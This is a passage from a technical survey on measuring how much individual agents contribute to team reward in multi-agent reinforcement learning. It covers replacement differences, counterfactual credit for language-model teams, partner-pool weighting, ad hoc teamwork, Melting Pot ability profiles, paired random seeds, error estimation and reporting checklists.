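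These two findings are compatible because one action usually changes the total very little. For one of the critics, the typical error in the predicted total was about 80 times the typical credit measured by replay. An error of that size is small compared with the total but much larger than the difference between two actions. In 19 to 47 of the 64 cases, depending on the critic, none of the 20 actions changed the result in any of the 16 replays, but the critic still gave them credit. The critics ranked the actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as they had before any training.

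It remains unclear whether the critics ranked any one agent's actions correctly. Moghaddasi tried 256 replays per action for one critic, but the true order was still too uncertain to judge its ranking. The critics' errors alone cannot explain why learned credit trained no better teams than the shared reward, because in four of the eight runs the policy had frozen and could no longer improve. Removing the limit that caused the freezing still gave learned credit no clear advantage. The retrained teams scored 27.3%, against 26.6% for new runs with the shared reward.

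### Scoring each agent at every step

Replay requires a simulator that can return to a saved moment, and trying every agent at every step takes many runs. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (AAAI 2025) introduces EMAI, which instead learns which agents matter least to the team's reward at each step. It pairs every agent in a finished team with a "masking agent" that either keeps the agent's action or replaces it with a random one. Training rewards the masking agents for randomising as many actions as possible while keeping the team's total reward close to its normal level, which the researchers estimate from 500 ordinary episodes. EMAI treats an agent as important at a given step if its masking agent is unlikely to randomise its action. The method needs only the agents' observations and actions, not their internal workings.

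The researchers tested EMAI on seven tasks: three StarCraft battles, two soccer scenarios and two navigation problems. At every step, they randomised the action of the agent with the highest importance score, and measured how much the episode's reward changed. They divided this by the change from randomising a randomly chosen agent's action, so a score of 1 means the method does no better than random choice. EMAI scored between 1.22 and 4.34, and on every task it beat three other methods, by 11% to 118%. One of these was designed to find the important moments for a single agent, and the other two derived importance from values or gradients inside the trained system. In the largest battle, with 27 units against 30, all three scored close to or below 1.

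This test favours EMAI somewhat, because it measures the damage done by random actions, which is what EMAI learns to predict. The test also covers only the top-ranked agent, not the order of the rest. An importance score is a probability, not an amount of reward, so adding up the scores over an episode does not give a replacement difference.

The scores seem to be highest at sensible moments. In a soccer counter-attack, the player ranked most important was first the one carrying the ball, then the one running to receive the pass, and finally the one with a chance to shoot. In a more practical test, the researchers recorded what important agents did in high-scoring episodes. When the agent ranked most important met a similar situation and chose a different action, they substituted the recorded one. This raised the average reward in all seven tasks, and by more than when another method chose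 the agent. In the counter-attack the gain was 1.44, while the other methods' results ranged from a loss of 0.63 to a gain of 0.07.

### Removing a language model from a joint answer

When a language-model agent writes only one message in an episode, replacing its action is the same as replacing its whole policy. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-member team in which a Thinker writes out some reasoning about a mathematics problem and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. The paper's method, CCPO, has the Solver answer the same problem again without the Thinker's message. The Thinker's credit is the score of the joint answer minus the score of the Solver's answer alone.

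The Solver's policy stays fixed here, but its text changes. The score depends only on the Solver's answer, so if that text stayed the same, the Thinker's credit would always be zero, like the lookout's. The method cannot treat the Solver in the same way, because a team without a Solver gives no answer. Instead, the Solver's reward blends the joint score with the score it gets working alone, with more weight on the joint score when the Thinker has been helpful in the past. The Solver therefore practices working alone, which avoids the problem of teammates that have never encountered the stand-in.

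The result of a single comparison of this kind is mostly luck. Suppose the Solver is right half the time whether or not it sees the message. In a quarter of the comparisons, the joint answer will be right and the solo answer wrong, and in another quarter the reverse will happen, so a Thinker that contributes nothing gets a credit of +1 or −1 half the time. Its credit averages out to about zero only over many comparisons.

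The gains in training were modest. With four base models, teams trained with CCPO scored 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points higher on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, than teams trained with a shared reward. On AMC23, a smaller set of competition problems, CCPO's results ranged from 15 points better to 12.5 points worse. With a different training algorithm, one model lost 2.6 points on MATH500. Li and colleagues ran each experiment once and gave CCPO more computation than the shared reward, so a difference of a point or two may mean very little.

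They also removed the Thinker from three finished teams, which gives an ordinary replacement difference with no agent as the stand-in. The Thinker's contribution to MATH500 accuracy was 4.6 points in one team (61.0% with it, 56.4% without), 1.4 points in another (53.4% and 52.0%) and 1.6 points in the third (77.6% and 76.0%).

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing an agent gives the wrong measure for training, because it measures the value of having the agent there rather than the value of the particular message it wrote. The paper's method, C3, goes back to the same point in the conversation, has the agent write several alternative messages, and lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one. A message's credit is its average result minus the average result of the alternatives. C3 makes the same comparison as COMA, but with real runs in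 place of the critic's predictions. CCPO uses a difference reward with an empty message as the default.

Suppose a Solver alone is right 50% of the time. Half of the Thinker's messages are good and raise this to 90%, and the other half leave it at 50%.

| | Compared with no message | Compared with the Thinker's average message |
|---|---|---|
| Good message | +40 points | +20 points |
| Useless message | 0 | −20 points |
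| Average | +20 points | 0 |

Both comparisons put the good message 40 points ahead of the useless one, but only the first shows that the Thinker is worth 20 points to the team. The second is better suited to training because it discourages useless messages. However, training methods that subtract the average credit for each problem will remove the constant difference between the two comparisons.

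Running the alternatives also ranked them far better than a critic did. In a two-agent team, Chen and colleagues compared both rankings with a reference based on 16 fresh runs per message. C3's ranking, from four runs per message, had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, close to the 0.73 between two references of this kind. A critic trained on the same kind of data reached 0.29. The actions were much easier to rank here than in the wildfire benchmark, probably because one message out of two has a large effect on the answer. At the opening message of a ten-agent chain, two halves of the data hardly agreed on the order (0.01).

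The same researchers measured the effect of removal in a team of three on 150 problems from MATH500. They erased the first agent's message and compared the result with the average over the messages it normally writes. On the 52 problems where that agent's choice of message most influenced the final answer and also affected the score, its presence raised the success rate by an average of 2 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ran from −8 to +19 points. Chen and colleagues call this quantity a bias because it distorts the credit for a message, but it is the replacement difference, which an evaluator would use to measure what the agent adds to the team.

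## Choosing the teammates and weighting them

The result of a swap also depends on the other teammates, whichever stand-in the evaluator uses and however long the swap lasts. In a simple example game, two agents each choose convention A or B at every step, like drivers choosing a side of the road. Both get 1 if their choices match and −1 if they don't. The partner pool contains A-players, which always choose A, and B-players, which always choose B. A random agent matches either kind half the time, so it scores 0 on average with every partner. With the random agent as the stand-in, any other agent's replacement difference therefore equals its score.

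An agent that always plays A therefore has a replacement difference of 1 with A-players and −1 with B-players. If A-players make up a share p of the pool, its mean is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1,

which is 0 in an evenly split pool and 0.8 in a pool that is 90% A. The agent does exactly the same thing in both.

We can also add an adaptive agent that guesses at the first step and then copies its partner's previous choice. In a ten-step episode, it averages 0 at the first step and gets 1 at each of the other nine, so it scores 0.9 with either kind of partner.

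| Agent | With A-players | With B-players | Mean, pool 50% A | Mean, pool 90% A | With best partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Always B | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Adaptive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

By its mean, the adaptive agent comes first unless one convention accounts for more than 95% of the pool.

The replacement policy cancels out when an evaluator compares two candidates for the same slot, but the teammates do not. The gap between the mean contributions of candidates a and b is

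Σ w(o) [R(a, o) − R(b, o)],

where o runs over the possible sets of teammates and w(o) is the weight of each set. If a does better than b with every set, no choice of weights can put b ahead. If a does better with some sets and worse with others, the weights decide which candidate comes first. An evaluator can find out which case applies by looking at the result for each set separately. Publishing those results also lets readers apply weights of their own.

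### The best partner and the typical one

Some scores use an agent's result with its best partner instead of its average across partners. In the convention game, this rule ranks the adaptive agent last, although it is the only one that works with every partner. The rule also ignores how common the best partner is. An agent that always plays A gets 1 even if the pool holds a single A-player and a thousand B-players. Adding partners to the pool can raise this score but never lower it, and random error inflates it further when the scores are estimates.

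The result with the best partner is the right one to use when an operator can choose the whole team. An operator who sends an agent into teams that others have assembled needs the mean across partners, and probably the worst result as well. The worst result is −1 for the agent that always plays A and 0.9 for the adaptive agent.

A mean score can also hide failures. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination*, studied populations of agents trained to work with one another in Overcooked. They found the partner with which each agent scored highest, excluding copies of itself, and counted how often each agent was another's best partner. With one existing training method, the mean reward kept rising as training added new agents, but eventually some older agents were the best partner for more agents than the new ones were. They call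 this "cooperative incompatibility". Their own method trains an agent more with the partners that others do badly with, and it outperformed earlier methods in Overcooked.

But counting arrows has the same weakness as the best-partner rule. In a pool with several A-players and several B-players, no arrow points at the adaptive agent, because an A-player scores 1 with another A-player and only 0.9 with the adaptive agent. Each agent's lowest score with any partner would show incompatibility more directly.

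### Where the weights come from

The 2014 paper that introduced cooperative anticipation gives a weight to every line-up pattern. To make this manageable, it assumes that an agent has the same weight in every slot and a pattern's weight is the product of its members' weights. This amounts to drawing each teammate independently. If A-players have a total weight of 0.9 and B-players 0.1, pairs of A-players have a total weight of 0.81, mixed pairs 0.18, and pairs of B-players 0.01.

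Independent weights are a poor fit when agents come in matched sets. Suppose a translator agent adds 1 to a team that mixes the two conventions and nothing to any other team. If the pool is evenly split between the conventions and two teammates are drawn independently, half of the teams are mixed, so the translator contributes 0.5 on average. If the two teammates instead come from the same developer and follow the same convention, no team is mixed and the translator contributes nothing, even though each individual agent is as common as before.

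Uniform weights count every agent in the pool equally, but the result still depends on how someone compiled the pool. With one A-player and one B-player in the pool, the agent that always plays A has a mean of 0. If the evaluator adds eight retrained versions of the A-player, nine of the ten partners play A and the mean rises to 0.8, though the pool contains no new behaviour. To avoid this, the evaluator can divide the weight among kinds of behaviour first, and then among the agents of each kind.

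A third option is to favour stronger agents. The 2014 paper suggests adjusting the weights during testing so that agents with better results get more weight. It also suggests starting with weak partners and moving to ones that match the level of the agent under test. Such weights keep incompetent partners from dominating the result, but strength is measured relative to a pool, so the weights can reward agents for following a popular convention. Suppose conventions A and B are equally good, but 60% of the pool plays A. An A-player then averages 0.2 and a B-player −0.2. If each round multiplies an agent's weight by one plus its score and then rescales the weights to sum to 1, the A-players' share rises from 60% to 69%, 84%, 96% and then more than 99%.

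A partner's weight is also separate from how often the evaluator runs it. An evaluator can spend half the episodes on B-players to measure their results more precisely, then give those results a weight of 0.1 when averaging.

The 2014 paper also calculated how much a badly chosen pool can restrict the values a property can take. For several properties scaled from 0 to 1, its "Left" range gives the values still possible with the pool that has the lowest maximum, and its "Right" range gives those still possible with the pool that has the highest minimum. All agents had equal weights, and the figures for Pac-Man and robot soccer were estimates.

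In all five games, a bad pool could prevent any evaluated agent's actions or rewards from varying with its partners, for instance because all the partners behaved identically. In matching pennies, the prisoner's dilemma and predator-prey, a bad pool could also give all evaluated agents the same score (proved for two of the games and conjectured for the prisoner's dilemma). Every replacement difference would then be zero, however skilled the focal agent. A good pool could guarantee that an agent's reward always changed with its partner in the prisoner's dilemma, but no pool could guarantee that two different agents would get different scores in any of these three games.

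### Swapping members of unfamiliar teams

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, built a swap test around the choice of partners. They wanted agents that could join teammates they had never met, as people do in a pick-up soccer game. A good newcomer should notice, for example, that its team has no goalkeeper and take that role. Their test compares two candidates, given a set of tasks, a pool of potential teammates and a minimum acceptable score:

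1. Draw a task.
2. Draw a team of at least two agents from the pool whose expected score on the task reaches the minimum.
3. Remove one member at random.
4. Run the task with the first candidate in the empty place, then with the second, and add each score to that candidate's total.
5. Repeat, and prefer the candidate with the higher total.

The test needs no replacement policy because both candidates fill the same places. It is explicitly relative, identifying which of the two is the better team player on these tasks with this pool. The candidates know the tasks and the pool in advance but not which teammates they will get. The pool can be infinite, and then they know only general limits, such as the teammates' top speed.

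The minimum score excludes teams in which no newcomer could make a difference, but it also changes the weights. In the convention game with 90 A-players and 10 B-players, requiring a score above zero removes all 900 mixed pairs, because they fail, and leaves 4,005 pairs of A-players and 45 pairs of B-players. After one member is removed, the remaining teammate is an A-player in 4,005 of 4,050 cases, or 98.9% instead of 90%. An agent that always plays A now averages 0.98 and ranks above the adaptive agent, which scores 0.9, even though the test is designed to find agents that adapt to their teammates.

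An evaluator could avoid this by drawing the remaining teammates directly, with the intended weights, and keeping them if at least one agent in the pool could join them to form a successful team. Every B-player would then stay in, because another B-player could join it.

The test counts the whole team's score, so a newcomer also gets credit for helping its teammates improve. Stone and colleagues describe work by Stone and Kraus on a pair of agents who take turns choosing among options with uncertain payoffs. The more knowledgeable agent can choose any of three options, but its teammate can choose only the two worst. Sometimes the knowledgeable agent does best to give up the highest immediate payoff and choose one of those two, so that its teammate can see what that option pays. This lowers its own payoff but raises the pair's total.

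Later research on ad hoc teamwork has mostly used a narrower range of teammates than the idea of an unknown teammate suggests. According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), the teammates usually differ only in style, follow simple hand-written rules or policies that no longer learn, and share one reward function with the newcomer. A high score with such teammates may be a poor guide to how well an agent would work with partners that have other abilities or goals. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) extends the approach to language models, which must cooperate through ordinary language without shared training or an agreed way of communicating.

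### Melting Pot and the abilities behind a score

Melting Pot is a suite of games for testing how agents behave with other agents. The agents under test form the focal population, and the ready-made agents around them form the background population. Each scenario combines a game world with a particular background population, so choosing scenarios also means choosing partners. The suite has more than 50 game worlds and 250 scenarios, covering topics such as trust, deception and reciprocation.

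The score is the average reward per focal agent. For a public contest, the organisers rescaled it so that 0 matched the worst of a set of reference results and 1 the best. The rescaled score is therefore a replacement difference, using the worst reference agents as replacements, divided by the gap between the worst and best results. When the focal population has several members, they all change at once, so the score describes the group rather than any one member.

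Twenty-three teams entered the contest, and the final round tested their entries on 51 scenarios they had not seen. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the results in *Beyond the high score* to estimate what each entry was good at. The organisers had labelled each scenario by which of 16 demands it made, such as following a convention or returning a favour. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicate demands and kept only those associated with lower scores, which left seven: helping newcomers, playing as a visitor, time pressure, convention following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

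They then fitted a separate statistical model to each entry. The model gives the entry an ability between 0 and 1 for each demand, plus a "base chance". It predicts the entry's score for a scenario by multiplying seven numbers, one per demand. Each number is the entry's ability if the scenario makes that demand, and the base chance if it does not. Strength in one ability therefore cannot fully make up for weakness in another.

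The estimates for two of the entries show why the mix of scenarios matters. The last two columns apply the formula to hypothetical scenarios that each make only one demand.

| Entry | Base chance | Visitor ability | Reciprocity ability | Predicted score, visitor demand only | Predicted score, reciprocity demand only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1, entry 1 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
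| Team 5, entry 9 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

In a contest with only these two scenarios, Team 1's entry would win if the visitor scenario had more than about 30% of the weight. As in the convention game, the weights would not affect how the entries behave.

To check the models, Tešić and colleagues averaged the scores over blocks of five episodes, fitted the models to 80% of the blocks and predicted the rest. For most entries, the models predicted scores better than the entry's mean did. They did about as well as linear regression and slightly worse than two more flexible machine-learning methods that do not estimate abilities. No method predicted well for several entries, so the researchers interpreted the profiles only of entries for which the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores. Predicting the remaining blocks was a fairly easy test, because blocks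 from the same scenarios appeared in both parts of the data. It shows that the profiles can predict more episodes with familiar partners, but it does not show whether they can predict results with new ones.

High scorers were stronger than low scorers in some cooperative abilities, but entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness or coping with time pressure, and some low scorers were better at helping newcomers, following conventions and reciprocating. High scorers did have a higher base chance, meaning that they did well in scenarios that required none of these abilities. The contest organisers had reported that the winner used hand-written rules tailored to particular games. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

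That may be right, but the base chances are weak evidence for it. A general skill such as finding one's way around the map would raise the base chance just as exploiting the contest would. An entry with a high average score is also almost bound to have a high base chance, because the base chance enters the prediction once for every demand a scenario does not make, and many of the demands are rare. The name is misleading too. The researchers describe the base chance as the chance of success when a scenario makes no demands, but their formula raises it to the seventh power in that case, so a base chance of 0.85 gives a predicted score of 0.32, and one of 0.76 gives 0.15.

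The evidence that some low scorers were better at particular kinds of cooperation is more useful, because an overall average hides these strengths. It is also uncertain, since some abilities were tested in only a handful of scenarios. Tešić and colleagues recommend that future contests label the demands of each scenario more carefully and include each demand in more scenarios.

### Teams with several unfamiliar agents

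Stone's test adds one newcomer to an existing team, whereas in N-agent ad hoc teamwork a developer supplies several members and unfamiliar agents fill the remaining places. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Each episode starts with a draw of the number of places for the developer's agents, followed by a draw of those agents from one pool and the unfamiliar ones from another. The evaluator must therefore weight the possible numbers of unfamiliar agents as well as their identities.

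An agent's measured contribution depends on which teammates it is tested with and how they are weighted. In the convention game with an evenly split pool, an agent that always plays A has a mean contribution of 0. If half of its partners instead come from its own developer and also play A, its mean rises to 0.5. Averaging over different mixtures of teammates can therefore make an agent seem to cooperate well with unfamiliar agents when it only does so with agents from its own developer. Reporting the result separately for each number of unfamiliar teammates would show the difference.

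Developers test these systems with teammates not seen in training, but McAlinden and colleagues draw the training and test teammates from the same distribution of types. Success in such a test shows that the agents can cope with new teammates of familiar types, but they could still fail with a new type.

Drawing teammates at random also makes it harder to judge an agent's actions. Suppose a team normally earns 10 with good partners and 2 with bad ones, and a certain action adds 1 in either case. A critic without information about the partners predicts the average, 6, so the action gets a credit of +5 with good partners and −3 with bad ones. A critic that also receives the unfamiliar agents' observations and actions predicts 10 or 2, so the credit is +1 in both cases. The average credit is the same for both critics, but the second gives a much steadier signal.

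McAlinden and colleagues prove that both kinds of credit are right on average if the critics are accurate. They also show that the extra information reduces noise, broadly, when partners that are good for the team in general are also good for the action in question. In their experiments, critics with this information did as well as or better than critics without it. The agents never receive it, so they still have to work out what their partners are like. An evaluator can remove the same kind of noise by running the focal agent and its replacement with the same sampled teammates.

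Other work has tried to divide a mixed team's reward among its members. In *Shapley Machine*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the developer's agents with credits designed to satisfy the rules that define the Shapley value, such as the rule that credits must add up to the team's total. Their follow-up, *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), adds a version without this rule and reports faster learning and better results with unfamiliar types of agents and conventions.

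The 2026 paper also splits a team's value into "internal cooperation" among the developer's agents and "external teamwork", which covers everything that involves an unfamiliar agent. Suppose the developer's one agent would earn 0.2 alone, an unfamiliar agent would earn 0.3 alone, and together they earn 0.9, which is 0.4 more than their separate earnings combined. Internal cooperation is then 0.2 and external teamwork is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Removing the developer's agent would lower the team's value by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, which matches neither part. External teamwork includes the 0.3 that the unfamiliar agent earns alone, so it does not measure how much the developer's agent contributes when working with strangers.

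The theory also assumes that two groups achieve at least as much together as the sum of what they achieve separately. Clashing conventions break this assumption. An A-player and a B-player each score 0 on average with a random agent, but −1 with each other.

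## Running enough episodes and stating the error

Averaging over teammates and positions takes many runs. Suppose a team has four slots, and an evaluator wants to calculate one agent's cooperative anticipation with a pool of five other agents. For each partner, the formula from Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo compares the reward with both agents present to the rewards when a random agent replaces one or the other. There are 12 ways to place the evaluated agent and its partner, five possible partners, 25 ways to fill the other two slots (an agent can appear twice) and three line-ups to compare. The formula includes 12 × 5 × 25 × 3 = 4,500 line-up evaluations, but most are repeats.

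| Line-up | Times named | Distinct line-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Focal agent and three from the pool | 1,500 | 4 × 5³ = 500 |
| Random agent in the focal agent's slot and three from the pool | 1,500 | 4 × 5³ = 500 |
| Focal agent, random agent and two from the pool | 1,500 | 12 × 5² = 300 |
| Total | 4,500 | 1,300 |

Each line-up in the first two rows appears three times in the formula, because any of the three teammates can count as the partner. Each line-up in the third row appears five times, because the random agent has replaced the partner and it no longer matters who the partner was. The evaluator can run each distinct line-up once and reuse the result. A plain replacement difference needs only the first two rows, or 1,000 line-ups.

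With n slots and m agents in the pool, the formula names 3n(n − 1)mⁿ⁻¹ evaluations, of which 2nmⁿ⁻¹ + n(n − 1)mⁿ⁻² are distinct. For a pool of five:

| Team size | Evaluations named | Distinct line-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 22 |
| 3 | 450 | 180 |
| 4 | 4,500 | 1,300 |
| 5 | 37,500 | 8,750 |
| 6 | 281,250 | 56,250 |

Opponents add to the count. In five-a-side soccer, a pool of five can fill the nine slots around one focal agent in 1,953,125 ways.

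If the result never depends on which agent fills which slot, the 1,300 line-ups reduce to 85 distinct mixes of agents. The evaluator then has to weight each mix by the number of line-ups it represents, because three different teammates can fill three slots in six ways, while three copies of one agent can fill them in only one.

Otherwise, evaluators usually sample. The 2014 paper defines a test as a random sample of episodes. Its formula multiplies each sampled result by the line-up's weight, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of those weights. This works if every line-up is equally likely to be drawn. But the paper also allows drawing line-ups in proportion to their weights, in which case the formula counts them twice. In the convention game with 90% A-players, the agent that always plays A should score 0.8, but the formula would give about 0.98. The evaluator can correct this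 by dividing each weight by the probability of drawing that line-up. For draws in proportion to the weights, this gives the plain average of the sampled results.

### Using the same random seeds

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If the evaluator runs the focal agent and its replacement with the same seeds and teammates, both face much the same luck, and some of it cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single episode's result, assumed equal for both agents, and ρ the correlation between the two results with the same seed. The variance of the difference is then

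2σ²(1 − ρ).

With σ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the variance of the difference within a pair is 2σ²(1 − ρ) = 0.512. After 400 pairs of episodes, the standard error of the mean difference is √(0.512/400) = 0.036. With separate seeds, ρ is 0 and the standard error is 0.057. A measured difference of 0.1 would have a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 0.17 with pairing and −0.01 to 0.21 without it. Reaching a standard error of 0.036 without pairing would take 1,000 episodes per agent instead of 400.

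Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested this in a simulated economy where 100 households and a government learn their policies. Sharma trained it with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. The correlations between paired results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 when the analysis used the pairing, and −0.097 to 0.018 when it treated the same runs as independent. These results come from one simulator, where the seeds seem to have largely determined which kind of tax system the government learned, so other environments may show less correlation.

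Pairing the two runs by giving them the same random draws helps most when they have little time to diverge. In Moghaddasi's single-step wildfire replays, the variance of the measured credit was 934 times larger when the replays with and without an agent's treatment used different random draws than when they used the same ones. With different draws, 47% of the credits were negative, although a treatment can never increase burning in the simulator.

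A whole-episode swap gives the runs much more time to diverge. Many simulators take all their random numbers from one sequence, so sharing a seed helps only while both runs use those numbers for the same events. If the focal agent in a soccer game attempts a tackle, which uses one random number, and an idle stand-in does not, every later event gets a different number in the two runs. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) reports that in disease simulations the first such difference destroys much of the correlation between the paired runs. A random stand-in can cause the problem from the first step, because it uses a random number for every action while a deterministic focal agent uses none. The correlation can even become negative, as Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) warn in *Realizing Common Random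 Numbers*, and pairing then increases the error.

They fix this by computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "tackle, slot 4, step 12", so extra events elsewhere don't change it. Someone still has to decide which events count as the same. For a swap, it makes sense to label events by slot rather than by agent, so that the focal agent and its stand-in get the same random numbers. Klein and colleagues use a similar method, with a separate random sequence for each kind of decision, and in some applications it cut the number of simulations needed more than tenfold.

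Buffalo and colleagues also suggest a check that is easy to adapt to swaps. The evaluator replaces the focal agent with an identical copy, except that the copy draws one extra random number at every step and doesn't use it. If the result changes, the random numbers in the original and swapped runs are not properly matched.

Using the same random numbers in both runs does not keep the games alike. If the focal agent moves play to the other end of the field, the same lucky bounce may decide the match in one run and have no effect in the other. As the correlation ρ approaches zero, pairing stops helping but does no harm. A few dozen trial pairs give a rough estimate of ρ.

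### Episodes, training runs and partners

Running more episodes reduces only the error from chance within episodes. Results also vary between partners and between training runs of the same method.

Suppose an agent's replacement difference varies from partner to partner with a standard deviation of 0.3, and paired episodes with the same partner vary as in the example above. If P partners each play k pairs of episodes, the variance of the mean is

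0.3²/P + 0.512/(Pk).

Increasing k shrinks only the second term.

| Partners | Pairs of episodes with each | Claim is about | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 | These three partners | ±0.015 |
| 3 | 3,000 | Partners in general | ±0.75 |
| 30 | 10 | Partners in general | ±0.14 |

The first two rows describe the same 9,000 pairs. These pairs measure the agent's contribution with these three partners very precisely, but provide little information about its contribution with a fourth. The margin is so wide partly because three results give only a rough estimate of how much partners vary, which means multiplying the standard error by 4.3 instead of the usual 2. The third row uses a thirtieth as many episodes, and its margin is less than a fifth as wide. Even this margin is valid only if the evaluator drew the partners at random from the population the claim is about.

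Running more line-ups does not solve the problem either. The 1,300 line-ups in the earlier count contain only five different partners. If these five are retrained copies of one agent, we may learn little more from them than from one partner.

Someone claiming that a training method produces good teammates has to train several agents with it, although measuring one finished agent requires only that agent. Moghaddasi based the intervals for each method on its eight trained teams, not on their 240 test episodes. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports a 95% margin of about 90% of the mean score with two training runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. In two of its eight environments, three runs gave a narrower interval than 20 did, because the first three happened to agree.

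*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trains every variant of its method with the same 50 seeds and subtracts the results seed by seed. It then computes intervals with a bootstrap, which redraws the 50 seeds with replacement many times and measures how much the mean varies. In a swap experiment, an evaluator who wants to generalise to new partners should redraw partners in the same way. This doesn't work well with three partners, because only ten different samples are possible.

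A mean can also be precise but misleading, as in the convention game, where a mean of 0 can come from scores of 1 and −1. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for multi-agent experiments, recommends running a quick statistical test for two-peaked results before making a claim. A plot of the scores for each partner would also show whether there are two peaks.

### The best partner's score is too high

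When an evaluator scores an agent by its result with its best partner, random error pushes the score up. Suppose the agent's true score is 0 with each of ten partners, and the evaluator estimates each score separately with a standard error of 0.1. The highest estimate will average about 0.15, and its usual 95% interval will lie entirely above zero about 22% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single partner chosen in advance.

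The bias grows with the number of partners, to about 0.25 for a hundred. Running four times as many episodes would halve it. Averaging over many focal agents would not remove it, because every agent's best score is too high. Using the same seeds for all ten partners reduces the bias, because shared luck raises or lowers all the estimates together. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.6, the bias falls from 0.15 to about 0.10. The lowest of the ten scores is too low by the same amount, which matters when the evaluator reports the worst partner.

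The remedy is to choose the partner on one set of episodes and score it on another, with new seeds. In the example, the chosen partner's second score averages 0, as it should. When partners do differ, the evaluator may not pick the best one, so the second score can be lower than the best partner's would be, but it is still the right estimate for the chosen partner. An evaluator with few episodes can split them in half, choose a partner on each half, score it on the other half, and average the two scores.

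The evaluation protocol in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) has a similar step. It tests teams on 32 episodes at regular intervals during training, then runs the best version for 320 more. Scoring that version only on the new episodes avoids the bias.

Choosing tasks after seeing the results is another form of the problem. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed published StarCraft results in which one training method, QMIX, had outperformed another, VDN, across 14 maps. When they picked only six of the maps, a typical number for a paper, the difference disappeared. The same could happen with partners, so it is safer to fix the list of partners in advance.

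### What to report

Gorsane and colleagues examined 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning from 2016 to 2022 and found no measure of uncertainty in a third of them. They recommend ten training runs per method, 95% intervals, reporting all settings, and making code and raw data public. Their protocol is designed for comparing training methods rather than swapping agents, and it doesn't specify a number of partners. For summarising across tasks, they also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results. This would be a poor way to summarise across partners because it can hide failures with a minority of them. If 80% of the pool plays A, an agent that always plays A has an interquartile mean of 1 even though it fails with the other 20%.

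A report on a swap experiment should therefore state:

- **The claim.** Does it concern one finished agent or a training method, and these partners or partners in general?
- **The comparison.** Name the replacement policy, the slots, the partner pool and its weights, and say whether any agent was still learning.
- **The counts.** Give the numbers of training runs, partners, line-ups and episodes separately, and say how the line-ups were drawn and which partners came from the same training run.
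- **The seeds.** Say what the paired runs shared, and give the correlation between their results.
- **The difference and its error.** Give an interval for the difference itself, not just one for each agent's score, and say whether it allows for new partners and new training runs. The checklist in the paper by Wang and colleagues also asks whether error bars show the standard deviation or the standard error. In the unpaired example, a single agent's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 but a standard error of 0.04.
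- **The separate results.** Show the result for each partner, including the worst.
- **Any selection.** Say how the evaluator chose the best partner, agent version or task, and whether the final score comes from new episodes.
- **The episode records.** Publish them with the scoring rules, including what happens to crashed or unfinished runs. Masters and Liu (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, document 37 cases in which reporting rules can change the success rate, cost or timing calculated from the same evidence.

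## Telling individual skill from coordination

Running more episodes makes a replacement difference more precise, but it doesn't show why an agent raises its team's reward. The agent may work well with its partner, or it may simply be good at its own job.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo point out that the designer of the two separate mazes could reward each agent for its own result, adjust the rewards so they always add up to the same amount, give both agents the average, or combine the results in some other way. Some of these rules make the agents' rewards highly correlated, but the agents cannot coordinate under any of them because the mazes are separate.

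In this example, a solved maze scores 1 and an unsolved one −1, and both agents receive the average. Competent agents always solve their mazes and random agents never do. The table compares two competent agents in the mazes with two A-players in the convention game, where a pair earns 1 for matching choices and −1 for mismatched ones.

| | Separate mazes | Convention game |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with both agents | 1 | 1 |
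| Reward with the first agent and a random agent | 0 | 0 |
| Reward with a random agent and the second agent | 0 | 0 |
| Reward with two random agents | −1 | 0 |
| Replacement difference of either agent | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperative anticipation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction term | 0 | 1 |

Replacing either agent lowers the team's reward by 1 in both games. Cooperative anticipation adds up the two agents' rewards when they work together, subtracts what each earns beside a random agent, and divides by four, so it is (1 + 1 − 0 − 0)/4 = 0.5 in both games. Neither score uses the reward that two random agents earn together, the only result that differs between the games.

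The formula for cooperative anticipation is based on an informal definition, under which two agents coordinate if they earn more together than each earns with a random agent. The agents in the mazes coordinate by that definition. Action dependency can detect such cases, but the anticipation score doesn't include action dependency.

### A two-by-two experiment

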